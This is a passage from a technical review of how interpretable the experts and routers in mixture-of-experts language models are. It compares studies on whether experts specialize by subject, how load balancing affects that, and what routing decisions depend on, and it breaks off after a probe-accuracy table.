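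A newer comparison suggests the opposite. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained dense and MoE models with 19 layers on 10 billion tokens. They studied the vector that a whole layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the neurons inside experts. A language model described each coordinate of this vector from passages where that coordinate was high, then tested the description on new passages. The test score subtracts the effect of vague descriptions that also fit other coordinates. The standard MoE model scored 0.268, below the dense model's 0.375.

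The two results are compatible. Each expert may have clean neurons, but all the chosen experts add their outputs into the same coordinates, where they mix. Examining the neurons and examining the layer's output could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses one sparse dictionary to represent the activations of both a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and a dense one. The dictionary explained about 87% of the variation in the activations. It contained far fewer features specific to the MoE model than to the dense model, and the MoE-specific features were active more often than the shared ones. If sparse routing produced many narrow specialists, one might expect the MoE-specific features to be active less often. Nobody has yet checked what these features mean, and the method may not suit two models with such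 different structures.

### Experts designed to be readable

Standard MoE models are built for efficiency, so some researchers have redesigned the experts to be easier to understand. In Yang and colleagues' MoE-X, the experts use ReLU, and the router favours those it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. It bases this estimate on the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert. The table compares MoE-X with other designs on chess. Reconstruction measures how well the state of the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

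| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER (one neuron per expert) | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal split | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical split | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X barely improved coverage, so its best single neurons were about as good as those of a standard MoE model. Most of the gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, which scored 0.829 without the new router and cut the average number of non-zero activations from about 4,091 to 166. The effect on performance was small and inconsistent. On web text, the smaller MoE-X did worse than a standard MoE model (a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4), but the larger one did slightly better than its standard counterpart (14.8, compared with 15.4).

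SoLU, PEER and Monet had all been linked to better interpretability, but they scored below the ordinary dense model, so Yang and colleagues call for a re-evaluation of such claims. Their test measures neurons, however, while Monet's designers make their claim about experts.

### Monet and the removal of knowledge

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts, so that each could handle a very narrow concept. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so the horizontal version assembles each one from two halves. It has 512 bottom halves U and 512 top halves V, and expert (i, j) combines bottom half i with top half j. The router scores the halves separately and multiplies the scores. Leaving out offsets, each group of routing scores (the layer has several) gives

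$$\sum_i\sum_j g_i\,g'_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_i x) = \Bigl(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Bigr)$$

where σ is the activation function. The right-hand side contains 1,024 separate parts, not 262,144. If the router activates experts (1, 1) and (2, 2), it must activate (1, 2) and (2, 1) as well. Yang and colleagues suspect that this interdependence is why Monet scored badly on chess.

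One expert responded to "Bay" in place names and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues also deleted experts by subject. They assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it for that subject as for any other. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the score on chemistry questions by 5.5 percentage points, and deleting the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7 points. The average drop across all 14 subjects was 2.7 points, and the effects on other subjects were mostly smaller.

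But a Monet model of this size answers only about 34 or 35% of the questions correctly, and guessing would score 25%. An average loss of 2.7 points is therefore about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. The deleted experts were fairly pure, but the model could still access most of the knowledge the test can detect without them.

Deletion worked better in a version trained on computer code. Its score is the share of programming problems it solves in at least one of 100 attempts.

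| Experts deleted | Points lost in that language | Average points lost in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.6 | 1.1 |
| PHP | 26.6 | 1.1 |
| Java | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| Lua | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| C++ | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose router scores correlated with toxic text. They then sampled many continuations of each toxic prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Deleting 4.1% of all experts lowered that share from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. With 14.4% deleted, the share was still 56%, and benchmark scores fell by about one point.

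Monet performed slightly worse than a dense model of similar total size. At about 1.3 billion parameters, with no examples in the prompt, the dense model averaged 48.4% on eight benchmarks, Monet's vertical version 47.8%, and its horizontal version 46.3%.

Very small experts can also store information in combinations. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on a design that builds on PEER and Monet, gives the example of two units that are often active together. One alone could mean "dog", the other alone "cat", and both together "bird". Someone labelling each unit separately would miss the "bird" meaning. The project's developer, whose model allows up to 12 experts per layer at each token, plans to check whether pairs of experts are active together in patterns that their separate activity doesn't predict. Such patterns would be only a warning sign, since ordinary concepts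 such as hospitals and nurses also occur together.

### Factorized experts and separate outputs

Factorization is another way to afford many experts. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, build every expert's weight matrix from the same R components. In one version, expert n has the matrix

$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{nr}\,b_r\,a_r^{\top}$$

where the vectors a and b are common to all experts and only the coefficients c differ. The layer can add up the coefficients of all the active experts first and never has to build their matrices. Removing one expert removes its combination but leaves every component available to the others.

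The researchers fine-tuned image classifiers with such layers and removed one expert at a time. For each expert, they recorded the fraction of accuracy lost in each of 1,000 image classes and measured how far these losses were from a perfect result, in which one class loses all its accuracy and the others lose none. The measure is demanding because it combines purity and exclusivity. If removing an expert affects only one class, and that class loses just 30% of its accuracy, the distance is still 0.7. The average distance fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. However, the average leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing, and the layers were at or next to the output, where specializing by class is easiest.

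In language models, Oldfield and colleagues show specialization only through examples, such as an expert for compound adjectives. Their factorized version of GPT-2, with 256 experts per block, had a slightly higher loss than the ordinary model (2.886 or 2.893, depending on the type of factorization, compared with 2.876).

*Mixture of Wide Experts* uses a design of the same name to address the mixing that Mankash and colleagues found in the output of standard MoE layers. Each of its 768 experts reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one coordinate, which no other expert in that layer can change. The router picks 38 experts per token, so the other 730 coordinates receive nothing from the layer. The experts' coordinates scored 0.523 for specificity, about twice the standard MoE model's score and slightly above the 0.489 of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. Loss was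 2.417, a little better than the dense model's 2.452 but clearly worse than the standard MoE model's 2.22. Letting experts write to shared coordinates evidently helps prediction, although the standard MoE model also had about a third more parameters.

The separation holds only within one layer. Mankash and colleagues note that attention and later layers can still combine the coordinates into distributed representations. Experts in different layers can also write unrelated concepts to the same coordinate of the residual stream.

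## Whether each expert handles one subject

An expert can contain clean neurons and still handle many subjects. An engineer who wants to remove medical knowledge has to consider the whole expert, because the router switches experts on and off as units. There are three competing accounts of what an expert does. It may specialize in a subject, as the label "medical text" suggests. It may handle a kind of token, such as prepositions or closing brackets, regardless of subject. Or it may handle a collection of small, unrelated topics. Removing one expert is a sensible way to remove medical knowledge only if the first account is right.

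### Why the early reports disagreed

In 2024, Mixtral's developers measured how often each expert received text from different parts of the Pile, a collection with labelled sources such as GitHub and PubMed, and found no obvious pattern by topic. OpenMoE's developers found that experts specialized regardless of context, and that the router settled its assignments early in training. According to Ternovtsii and Bilak's *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), DeepSeekMoE's developers reported that dividing a layer into many small experts improved specialization. OLMoE's developers found clearer specialization by subject in their model than in Mixtral.

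Some of the disagreement probably comes from the number of experts. Mixtral has eight per layer and uses two for each token, so an average expert processes a quarter of all tokens and can hardly be limited to a narrow subject. In OLMoE, an average expert processes an eighth. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes another part of the disagreement to how training spreads tokens evenly across experts.

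The token also doesn't fully explain which experts activate, even in Mixtral. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compares the experts that a word activates in 1,000 pairs of sentences. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the experts overlapped less when the word's meaning differed between the two sentences. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example from another model, in which "bank" activated largely different experts after "muddy river" than after "central". The few experts that activated in both cases mostly handled function words.

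### Standing committees

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a few experts dominate regardless of subject. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 ordinary experts per layer and two more that are always active.

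For each layer, they averaged the weight that the router gave each expert in each domain, then ranked the experts within each domain. If k is the number of experts the model uses per token, the candidates were the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of domains. From these they picked the experts that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains, and called this group a standing committee.

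The top experts for any two domains were nearly the same. On average, the experts on both lists made up about 87% of all the experts on either list. Two lists of eight with that overlap would share about 7.4 experts, whereas two random lists of eight drawn from 64 experts would share one on average. Committees had one to five members and received between 14% and 70.5% of the routing weight in their layer.

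Wang and colleagues recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each input. If these figures held for all tokens, they would rule out subject specialists fairly decisively. The paper measures how unequal the weights are with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when one expert receives all of it. If a layer sent every question to the same k of its N experts in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, and the measured values are only slightly higher than that.

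| Model | Experts used | 1 − k/N | Measured Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

At the last token, each layer seems to use almost the same experts for every question. Wang and colleagues interpret Qwen3's higher coefficient as a sign that larger pools of experts increase centralization, but choosing 8 experts from 128 instead of from 64 raises the coefficient by itself.

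The last token is also unlikely to be typical. Developers normally train these models to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and under perfect balance four of 64 experts would receive about 6% of the weight, not 70.5%. MMLU questions are all multiple choice with four options, and prompts for such tests usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:". The model has to predict a letter there whether the question is about chemistry or law, so a shared prompt format could produce much of the overlap.

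Wang and colleagues checked this with 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. DeepSeek-V2-Lite still had committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, so concentration doesn't require multiple-choice questions. But in the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, only 8 of the 32 committee members from MMLU reappeared. About one would reappear by chance, so a few experts may be used for many kinds of input, while most of the membership depends on the input. The language and the format both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

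Which experts belong to a committee also depends on how many experts the router is set to choose. OLMoE's router normally chooses eight. When it chose six instead, only 39% of the original committee members remained, and when it chose twelve, fewer than 30% did.

### What happens when the committee is switched off

Wang and colleagues then switched off the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time and rescaled the remaining routing weights. The table covers four of the eleven layers they tested.

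| Layer with its committee off | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 1 | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These effects are large, particularly in layer 10, where the committee is a single expert, but they don't look like a loss of knowledge or reasoning. A model guessing at random would be right on about a quarter of the questions it answered. With the layer 26 committee turned off, the model answered 62% of the questions and was right on only one in twenty of those. It probably could no longer give its answers in the expected form, or had become strongly biased towards certain answers.

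Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare the committees with random experts or with experts used equally often, so it's unclear how much of the damage is specific to the committees. The comparison matters because *From Observation to Intervention* found that OLMoE lost little on typical tokens even without seven of a layer's eight active experts. The two experiments used different models, text and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how much one expert matters.

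Wang and colleagues also looked at which words activate committee members. Words used to pose questions, such as "Which" and "Suppose", activated them in several domains, and so did "the", "a" and "in". Specialist terms went to many different experts. The researchers conclude that committees organize reasoning and grammar and that other experts supply knowledge. The routing does suggest that committees help process common words, but it doesn't show that they reason, because an expert can process the word "Suppose" without doing any reasoning.

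### Many small topics in one expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue for the third account, which they call superposed specialization. Text contains far more small topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. A superposed expert would handle unrelated topics, unlike a medical specialist, which would handle related ones such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures.

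To find an expert's topics, they trained or obtained SAEs for the residual stream of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses 4 of 32 experts per token. They then estimated how much each SAE feature helps an expert to be chosen:

$$m_i = h_i-\tau_i, \qquad c_{if} = z_f\,d_f^{\top}\nabla_x m_i$$

Here h_i is the router's score for expert i, and τ_i is the k-th highest score among the other experts, so the router chooses expert i when the margin m_i is positive. Feature f has activation z_f and direction d_f, and c_if estimates how much the feature adds to expert i's margin. For each expert, the researchers ranked features by their average positive contribution when the router chose that expert, minus the average when it didn't.

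SAE features predicted routing well. The table gives F1 scores for one layer of each model. Always predicting that an expert will be chosen would score about 0.22.

| Information used for the prediction | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The token account fits OLMoE much better than it fits gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, keeping only one active feature per token reduced the score from 0.730 to 0.185, so the router evidently combines many features.

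To find out whether an expert's topics were related, Lasy and colleagues took its 20 highest-ranked features, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A pure specialist's features would all fall into one cluster. Random features would occupy about 16.6 clusters (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)) if the clusters were equally large. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each at the deepest layer tested. This puts them about a third of the way from random collections to pure specialists.

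One cluster is a strict standard for a specialist, though. Medicine is so broad that even a perfect medical expert might have features in 4 or 5 of the 50 clusters. The count also doesn't reflect how often each topic occurs, so an expert that handled medical text 90% of the time would look mixed if most of its 20 features came from the other 10%. And if the clusters differ much in size, random features would occupy fewer than 16.6, which would put the real experts closer to chance. Exactly where the experts fall between specialized and random is therefore uncertain, but 11 clusters are still hard to reconcile with one subject per expert.

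The examples also look mixed. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For most pairs of an expert and a source, the expert received text from that source about as often as it occurs in the whole collection, or less often. Some experts did strongly prefer GitHub or scientific papers. This is evidence against experts specializing by source, but an expert for statistics would receive text from many sources, so it could go undetected in this test.

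### How an accurate label can describe a mixed expert

These results don't necessarily contradict the one-sentence labels of Herbst and colleagues, most of which scored above 0.8. Those labels cover only an expert's strongest contributions, whereas Lasy and colleagues tried to explain all the tokens an expert receives.

A language model wrote one description of each expert, based on examples for the expert's top 45 features that showed where the router did and didn't choose that expert. A second model used the description to predict which new passages contained tokens routed to the expert.

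| Source of the description | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tokens (no written description) | 0.342 | 0.299 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| RouterInterp | 0.602 | 0.492 |

The labels scored far lower here than in the original study. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero. Part of the gap comes from a difference between the tests. Half of the original test passages belonged to the expert, compared with 15% here, so a model that always answered yes would score 0.67 on the original test and 0.26 on this one.

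An expert can therefore have one clear theme in its strongest contributions and many others in the rest, just as a SoLU neuron can appear to represent one concept at high activations and several at low ones. The importance of the other themes depends on how much of the expert's total contribution comes from text that fits its label. If the share is 90%, the label is a fair summary for most purposes, but if it is 20%, removing the expert will mostly remove contributions to text that doesn't fit the label.

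RouterInterp's descriptions are incomplete too. In gpt-oss-20b, with a slightly different SAE, they matched 64% of the passages that belonged to the expert, and 47% of the passages they matched did belong to it. Adding features kept improving the score, up to the 45 used, but it also made the descriptions longer for someone inspecting a model to read.

Lasy and colleagues discuss other 2026 studies that seem to support the idea that experts specialize by subject. In one, researchers removed half of a model's experts, and the model kept most of its ability to write code. In another, switching off a small set of experts turned refusals on or off. These results show that the experts take part in these behaviours but not that they do nothing else, which is the difference between exclusivity and purity.

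### Why a router would mix subjects

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which comes from the theory of superposition. Features interfere only when they are active together, so an expert can handle bruises and diodes with little interference, while anatomy and disease would often interfere with each other. This would make it useful to separate related topics. But related topics may also need similar processing, which they could share inside one expert, and that would favor keeping them together. The researchers leave open whether routers group tokens that need similar processing.

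The other explanation is load balancing. Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve fastest and attract even more. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. The penalty is 1 when all N experts receive equal shares of the tokens and higher when they don't.

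The penalty depends heavily on which tokens these averages cover. Suppose a layer has two experts and uses one per token, and training runs on two processors, one with computer code and the other with novels. A perfectly specialized router sends all the code to expert A and all the novels to expert B. If each processor calculates its own penalty, one expert receives all the tokens in each calculation, and the penalty is 2, the worst possible value. If the processors pool their counts, each expert receives half the tokens, and the penalty is 1, the best possible value. Calculating the penalty separately therefore penalizes the specialization that the designer wanted.

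Qiu and colleagues point out that most open-source training software did the calculation separately for each group of sequences. Each group typically contained only a few sequences, often from one subject. Under this rule, the router spreads each subject over all the experts, so every expert handles a mix of subjects.

### Changing the group over which load is balanced

Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to 43 billion parameters to compare the two calculations. In the smallest model, they also tested a random sample from the whole batch that was the same size as a small group.

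| Tokens used to balance the load | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sequences | 41.6% | 8.167 |
| 512 sequences | 43.5% | 8.038 |
| Random sample, as large as 4 sequences | 43.4% | 8.041 |

The random sample worked almost as well as the full batch, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens. Weakening the penalty over small groups didn't produce the same gain.

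Experts also specialized more by subject when the groups were larger. With small groups, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and English literature was spread almost evenly among the experts. With large groups, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematical tokens. Many of the same experts handled three kinds of Chinese text, and they hardly overlapped with those for code. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar result for two models with 16 billion parameters, where the one that didn't have to balance the load within each sequence had more specialized experts.

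These measurements show which experts a subject uses most, but not what else those experts handle. For example, an expert that takes 20% of the mathematical tokens might also take 15% of the legal ones. Qiu and colleagues note that they did not do more rigorous validation.

Changing the balancing rule partway through training helps less, because the router's choices settle early. Switching to large groups after a tenth of training improved perplexity only about half as much as using them from the start. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats group size as part of the training objective. It distinguishes five versions of balancing, three of which developers often call "global" without telling them apart.

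Group size can't fully explain how much experts specialize. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report in *EMO* that OLMoE's developers balanced over small groups and still saw more specialization than in Mixtral, and that Qwen3 used large groups. Yet in the standing-committee study, Qwen3's top experts overlapped between domains as much as those of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That would make sense if the overlap came mostly from the last token of the prompt.

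### Shared experts and the type of router

DeepSeekMoE introduced shared experts, which process every token and are meant to take over common knowledge and grammar so that the other experts can specialize. The evidence that this works is weak. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, but its standing committees consisted entirely of other experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared versions of their model, EMO, with and without a shared expert. With all experts in use and no further training, the shared expert raised accuracy on MMLU from 31.9% to 33.6%, but it slightly lowered accuracy whenever they kept only some of the experts.

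Ternovtsii and Bilak tried to make the router itself easier to read by giving each expert a learned vector called a semantic anchor. The router scores an expert by the cosine similarity between its anchor and the token's representation, so a person can see which tokens lie closest to which expert. They trained small models with 256 experts per layer on Wikipedia text, some with anchors and some with an ordinary router, and kept everything else the same.

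Anchors made almost no difference to how coherent the experts were. Three language models rated the coherence of each expert's ten most characteristic tokens on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model the expert came from. Anchors raised the average rating by 0.12 to 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. With both routers, the raters classified 44 to 54% of experts as syntactic, 18 to 37% as topical and the rest as mixed. Some experts had obvious subjects, such as tropical storms, but others handled superlatives or possessive pronouns. Lists of single tokens probably favour the syntactic label, since they omit the context that would reveal a subject.

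Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialization comes from the training recipe, not the type of router. Their recipe penalizes experts that are used too little or too much, ignores the filler tokens that pad short texts, and starts with one expert per token before moving to four. The experiment supports the claim about routers well. The clearest evidence for the claim about the recipe is that starting with two experts per token instead of one lowered the similarity of an expert's top tokens from about 0.36 to 0.33 with both routers.

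That similarity score comes from a text-embedding model, and a related score from the same model hardly correlated with the raters' judgements. RouterInterp used the same model to sort its features into clusters. The model probably handles full descriptions better than single tokens, but the weak correlation is another reason to treat the cluster counts as approximate.

### Training experts to work in groups

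A designer who wants subject specialists can also train for them directly. Some earlier methods divided the training text into fixed subjects and trained separate experts on each, which requires somebody to label the text and choose the subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min avoid labels by assuming that one document is usually about one subject. Their model, EMO, works as follows during training:

1. The router computes its probabilities for every token in a document and averages them.
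2. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. Each token chooses its eight experts from that pool.

Different documents can use different pools. The pool size d varies randomly between documents, because a model trained with one fixed size worked badly at others. EMO also has to balance its load over large groups. Training became unstable with small groups, because the balancing penalty spreads a document's tokens across experts while the pool confines them to a shared set.

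Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard model, each with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, on a trillion tokens. They grouped tokens by their routing. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names or definite articles. In EMO, they corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and music. This is good evidence that whether experts specialize by token or by subject depends on training.

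A test of whether a group of experts could work alone used a few example questions to find the experts most relevant to a subject, then deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts kept, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth kept, they lost about 15 and 3. Since the standard model scores 42.4% on MMLU and guessing would score 25%, a loss of 15 points leaves it with little measurable knowledge.

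The pools can also be added late in training. The table gives MMLU accuracy for EMO and for a standard model that used pools only in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Standard model with pools added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The full EMO model scored slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU and slightly lower on the other four sets of tests, including 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics.

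EMO's success doesn't conflict with RouterInterp, because EMO specializes groups of experts, and each expert could still belong to the groups for several unrelated subjects. A group also does worse outside its subject. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, groups of 32 and 8 experts from an EMO model trained on only 130 billion tokens performed worse than models of those sizes trained from scratch.

The more important experiment for the engineer would be to delete the 32 most medical experts in each layer and measure how well the rest of the model answers medical questions, both immediately and after brief retraining. Keeping only those experts shows that they are nearly sufficient for medical questions, but the other experts may hold much of the same knowledge. The experiment would also have to account for the shared expert, which processes every medical token and stays in the model whichever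 group the engineer deletes. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could exclude groups associated with gambling or adult content, or restrict access to risky biomedical knowledge, but they leave this for future work.

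## What routing decisions depend on and reveal

Since an expert rarely keeps to one subject, the router must be sorting tokens by more than subject. In most models the router is a single matrix, so it gives similar scores to tokens with similar vectors. That similarity can come from a shared subject, but also from writing style, the format of the prompt or the words the model is about to produce.

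### Similar vectors get similar scores

Let h be the vector that the router receives at a token and P the router's weight matrix, with one row per expert. The scores are then Ph. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, derive a limit on how much the scores of two tokens i and j can differ:

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\,\Pi_r\rVert\;\lVert \Pi_r(h_i-h_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

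Π_r keeps only the r directions that account for most of the vectors' size. The product on the right multiplies how strongly the router responds to those directions by how far apart the two tokens are in them. The last term covers all other directions and was negligible in DeepSeek-V2-Lite when r was 1,200 out of 2,048.

Tokens that are close in the main directions must therefore get similar scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because a router that turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores gives many different vectors the same scores. In all five models tested, pairs of tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but pairs with different vectors sometimes did too. The paper calls similarity of vectors both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

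Similar scores can also lead to different choices, because a small change can swap two experts near the cut-off. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 main directions, most tokens still had the same top-ranked expert, but over 40% had a different sixth-ranked expert.

The same geometry offers another way to see why balancing the load over small groups discourages specialization by subject. Suppose every vector in a batch is h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ averages to zero. If the scores are small, the average probability of expert e among N experts is about

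$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(1+(P\mu)_e-\overline{P\mu}\Bigr)$$

where the bar denotes the average over experts. An expert that responds to μ more than average gets more than its share of tokens. The balancing penalty is lowest when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, and adding the same amount to every score changes no choice. The penalty thus teaches the router to ignore whatever the tokens have in common. In a batch of purely medical text, that would include the signs that the text is medical.

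Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect in real training, where the router must also help predict text. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty, the router suppressed the shared direction. Two models trained without the penalty did not show this pattern, but their developers also used a different optimizer, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

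### Routing that follows the writer or the format

Routing choices, like vectors, depend on context. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but the two sets of experts overlapped less in later layers.

It is harder to say which features of the context affect routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

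Different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60% in routing. That was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same problem. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as which problem it solved. The researchers present this as a case where routing defies interpretation, but models differ in style and layout, and a router that responds to the whole vector will respond to those differences too. The 60% should also be compared with a baseline of about 33%, the overlap expected between two random halves of a layer's experts.

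Routing can also change once a model starts generating text. In later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was processing them. Researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. Prediction error on other prompts rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the text also included the model's answers.

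They suspect that the late layers are already preparing the model's standard opening, such as "We need to", which is much the same for every prompt. This could also explain part of the standing committees, which other researchers measured at the last token of each prompt. An engineer who labels experts from prompts alone could miss what they do during an answer. In another model, Ling-mini, some pairs of prompts that used nearly identical experts led to very different expert use in the answers, but which pairs would do so could not be predicted from the prompts.

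### Routers that never learn

Researchers can test how much a model's performance depends on what its router learns by preventing the router from learning. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi froze the routers of a small language model at their random starting weights and trained everything else in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (2024). With two of four experts active, perplexity on web text was 22.69, compared with 22.63 for learned routers. Drawing new random router weights at every training step raised perplexity to 26.88, slightly worse than a dense model with half as much feed-forward computation per token.

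A frozen router still sends similar vectors to the same experts, so earlier layers can learn to arrange the vectors to suit it. They can't do this if the router gets new weights at every step. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) removes the router's weights altogether. Its models have eight experts per layer and use eight of the 768 coordinates of each token's vector directly as the experts' scores. The table gives perplexity on two collections of text.

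| Source of the scores | LAMBADA | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Frozen random router | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| Eight coordinates of the vector | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| New random scores each time | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No experts (dense model) | 31.6 | 33.6 |

After training, tokens that went to different experts formed clearer groups in the eight routing coordinates than in other coordinates. The earlier layers had evidently learned to sort the tokens. This is a form of relocation, because the design assigns sorting to the router, but the rest of the network can learn to do it instead. A frozen router's weights contain no information about the training text, so the weights alone can't reveal what its experts do.

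*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports that even assigning tokens to experts by a fixed rule based on position raises perplexity only slightly. Perplexity was 36.0 with that rule and 35.0 with frozen random routing, compared with 33.9 for the paper's best learned routing of the same general type and 32.8 for a standard router. But a dense model with the same computation per token scored 34.5, better than either model with unlearned routing. Each token used only 12 very small experts per layer, so good routing could improve little. The other two studies provide a better test because their experts were larger, and in those studies content-blind routing seriously harmed performance.

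### Experts with overlapping territory

If experts divided the space of vectors neatly, each would receive vectors pointing in its own set of directions. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, checked this in six MoE models. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best described how its input vectors varied. They then divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the typical distance between an expert's overall set and the sets for small neighbourhoods of its own inputs.

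Two experts' territories differ about as much as one expert's overall territory differs from small parts of it. The ratio of the first difference to the second ranged from 0.78 to 1.06 across 18 layers, with a median of 0.97. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts occupy separate territory. The measure subtracts each expert's average input first, so it can't distinguish experts whose inputs vary in the same directions around different averages.

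Experts that overlap aren't necessarily interchangeable. Tian and colleagues calculated how much of each token's vector lay outside the directions of its chosen experts. In a typical layer, this remainder was 28% larger for an alternative set of equally heavily used experts. The lower-ranked chosen experts covered few new directions, but adding them still improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons; the other 15 were inconclusive. So an engineer can't conclude from two experts' similar inputs that they do the same work or that one can safely be deleted.

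### What the router can and cannot read

Because the router is a matrix, anyone can calculate exactly which part of a vector affects its choice. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the residual stream at each layer into two perpendicular parts:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad h^{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad P\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

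The columns of V are perpendicular directions that span the rows of P. The router's scores depend only on h^vis, but the chosen experts receive both h^vis and h^blind. h^vis has at most one dimension per expert, so at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict a token's top-ranked expert in six models. These are the approximate accuracies:

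| Part of the vector | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

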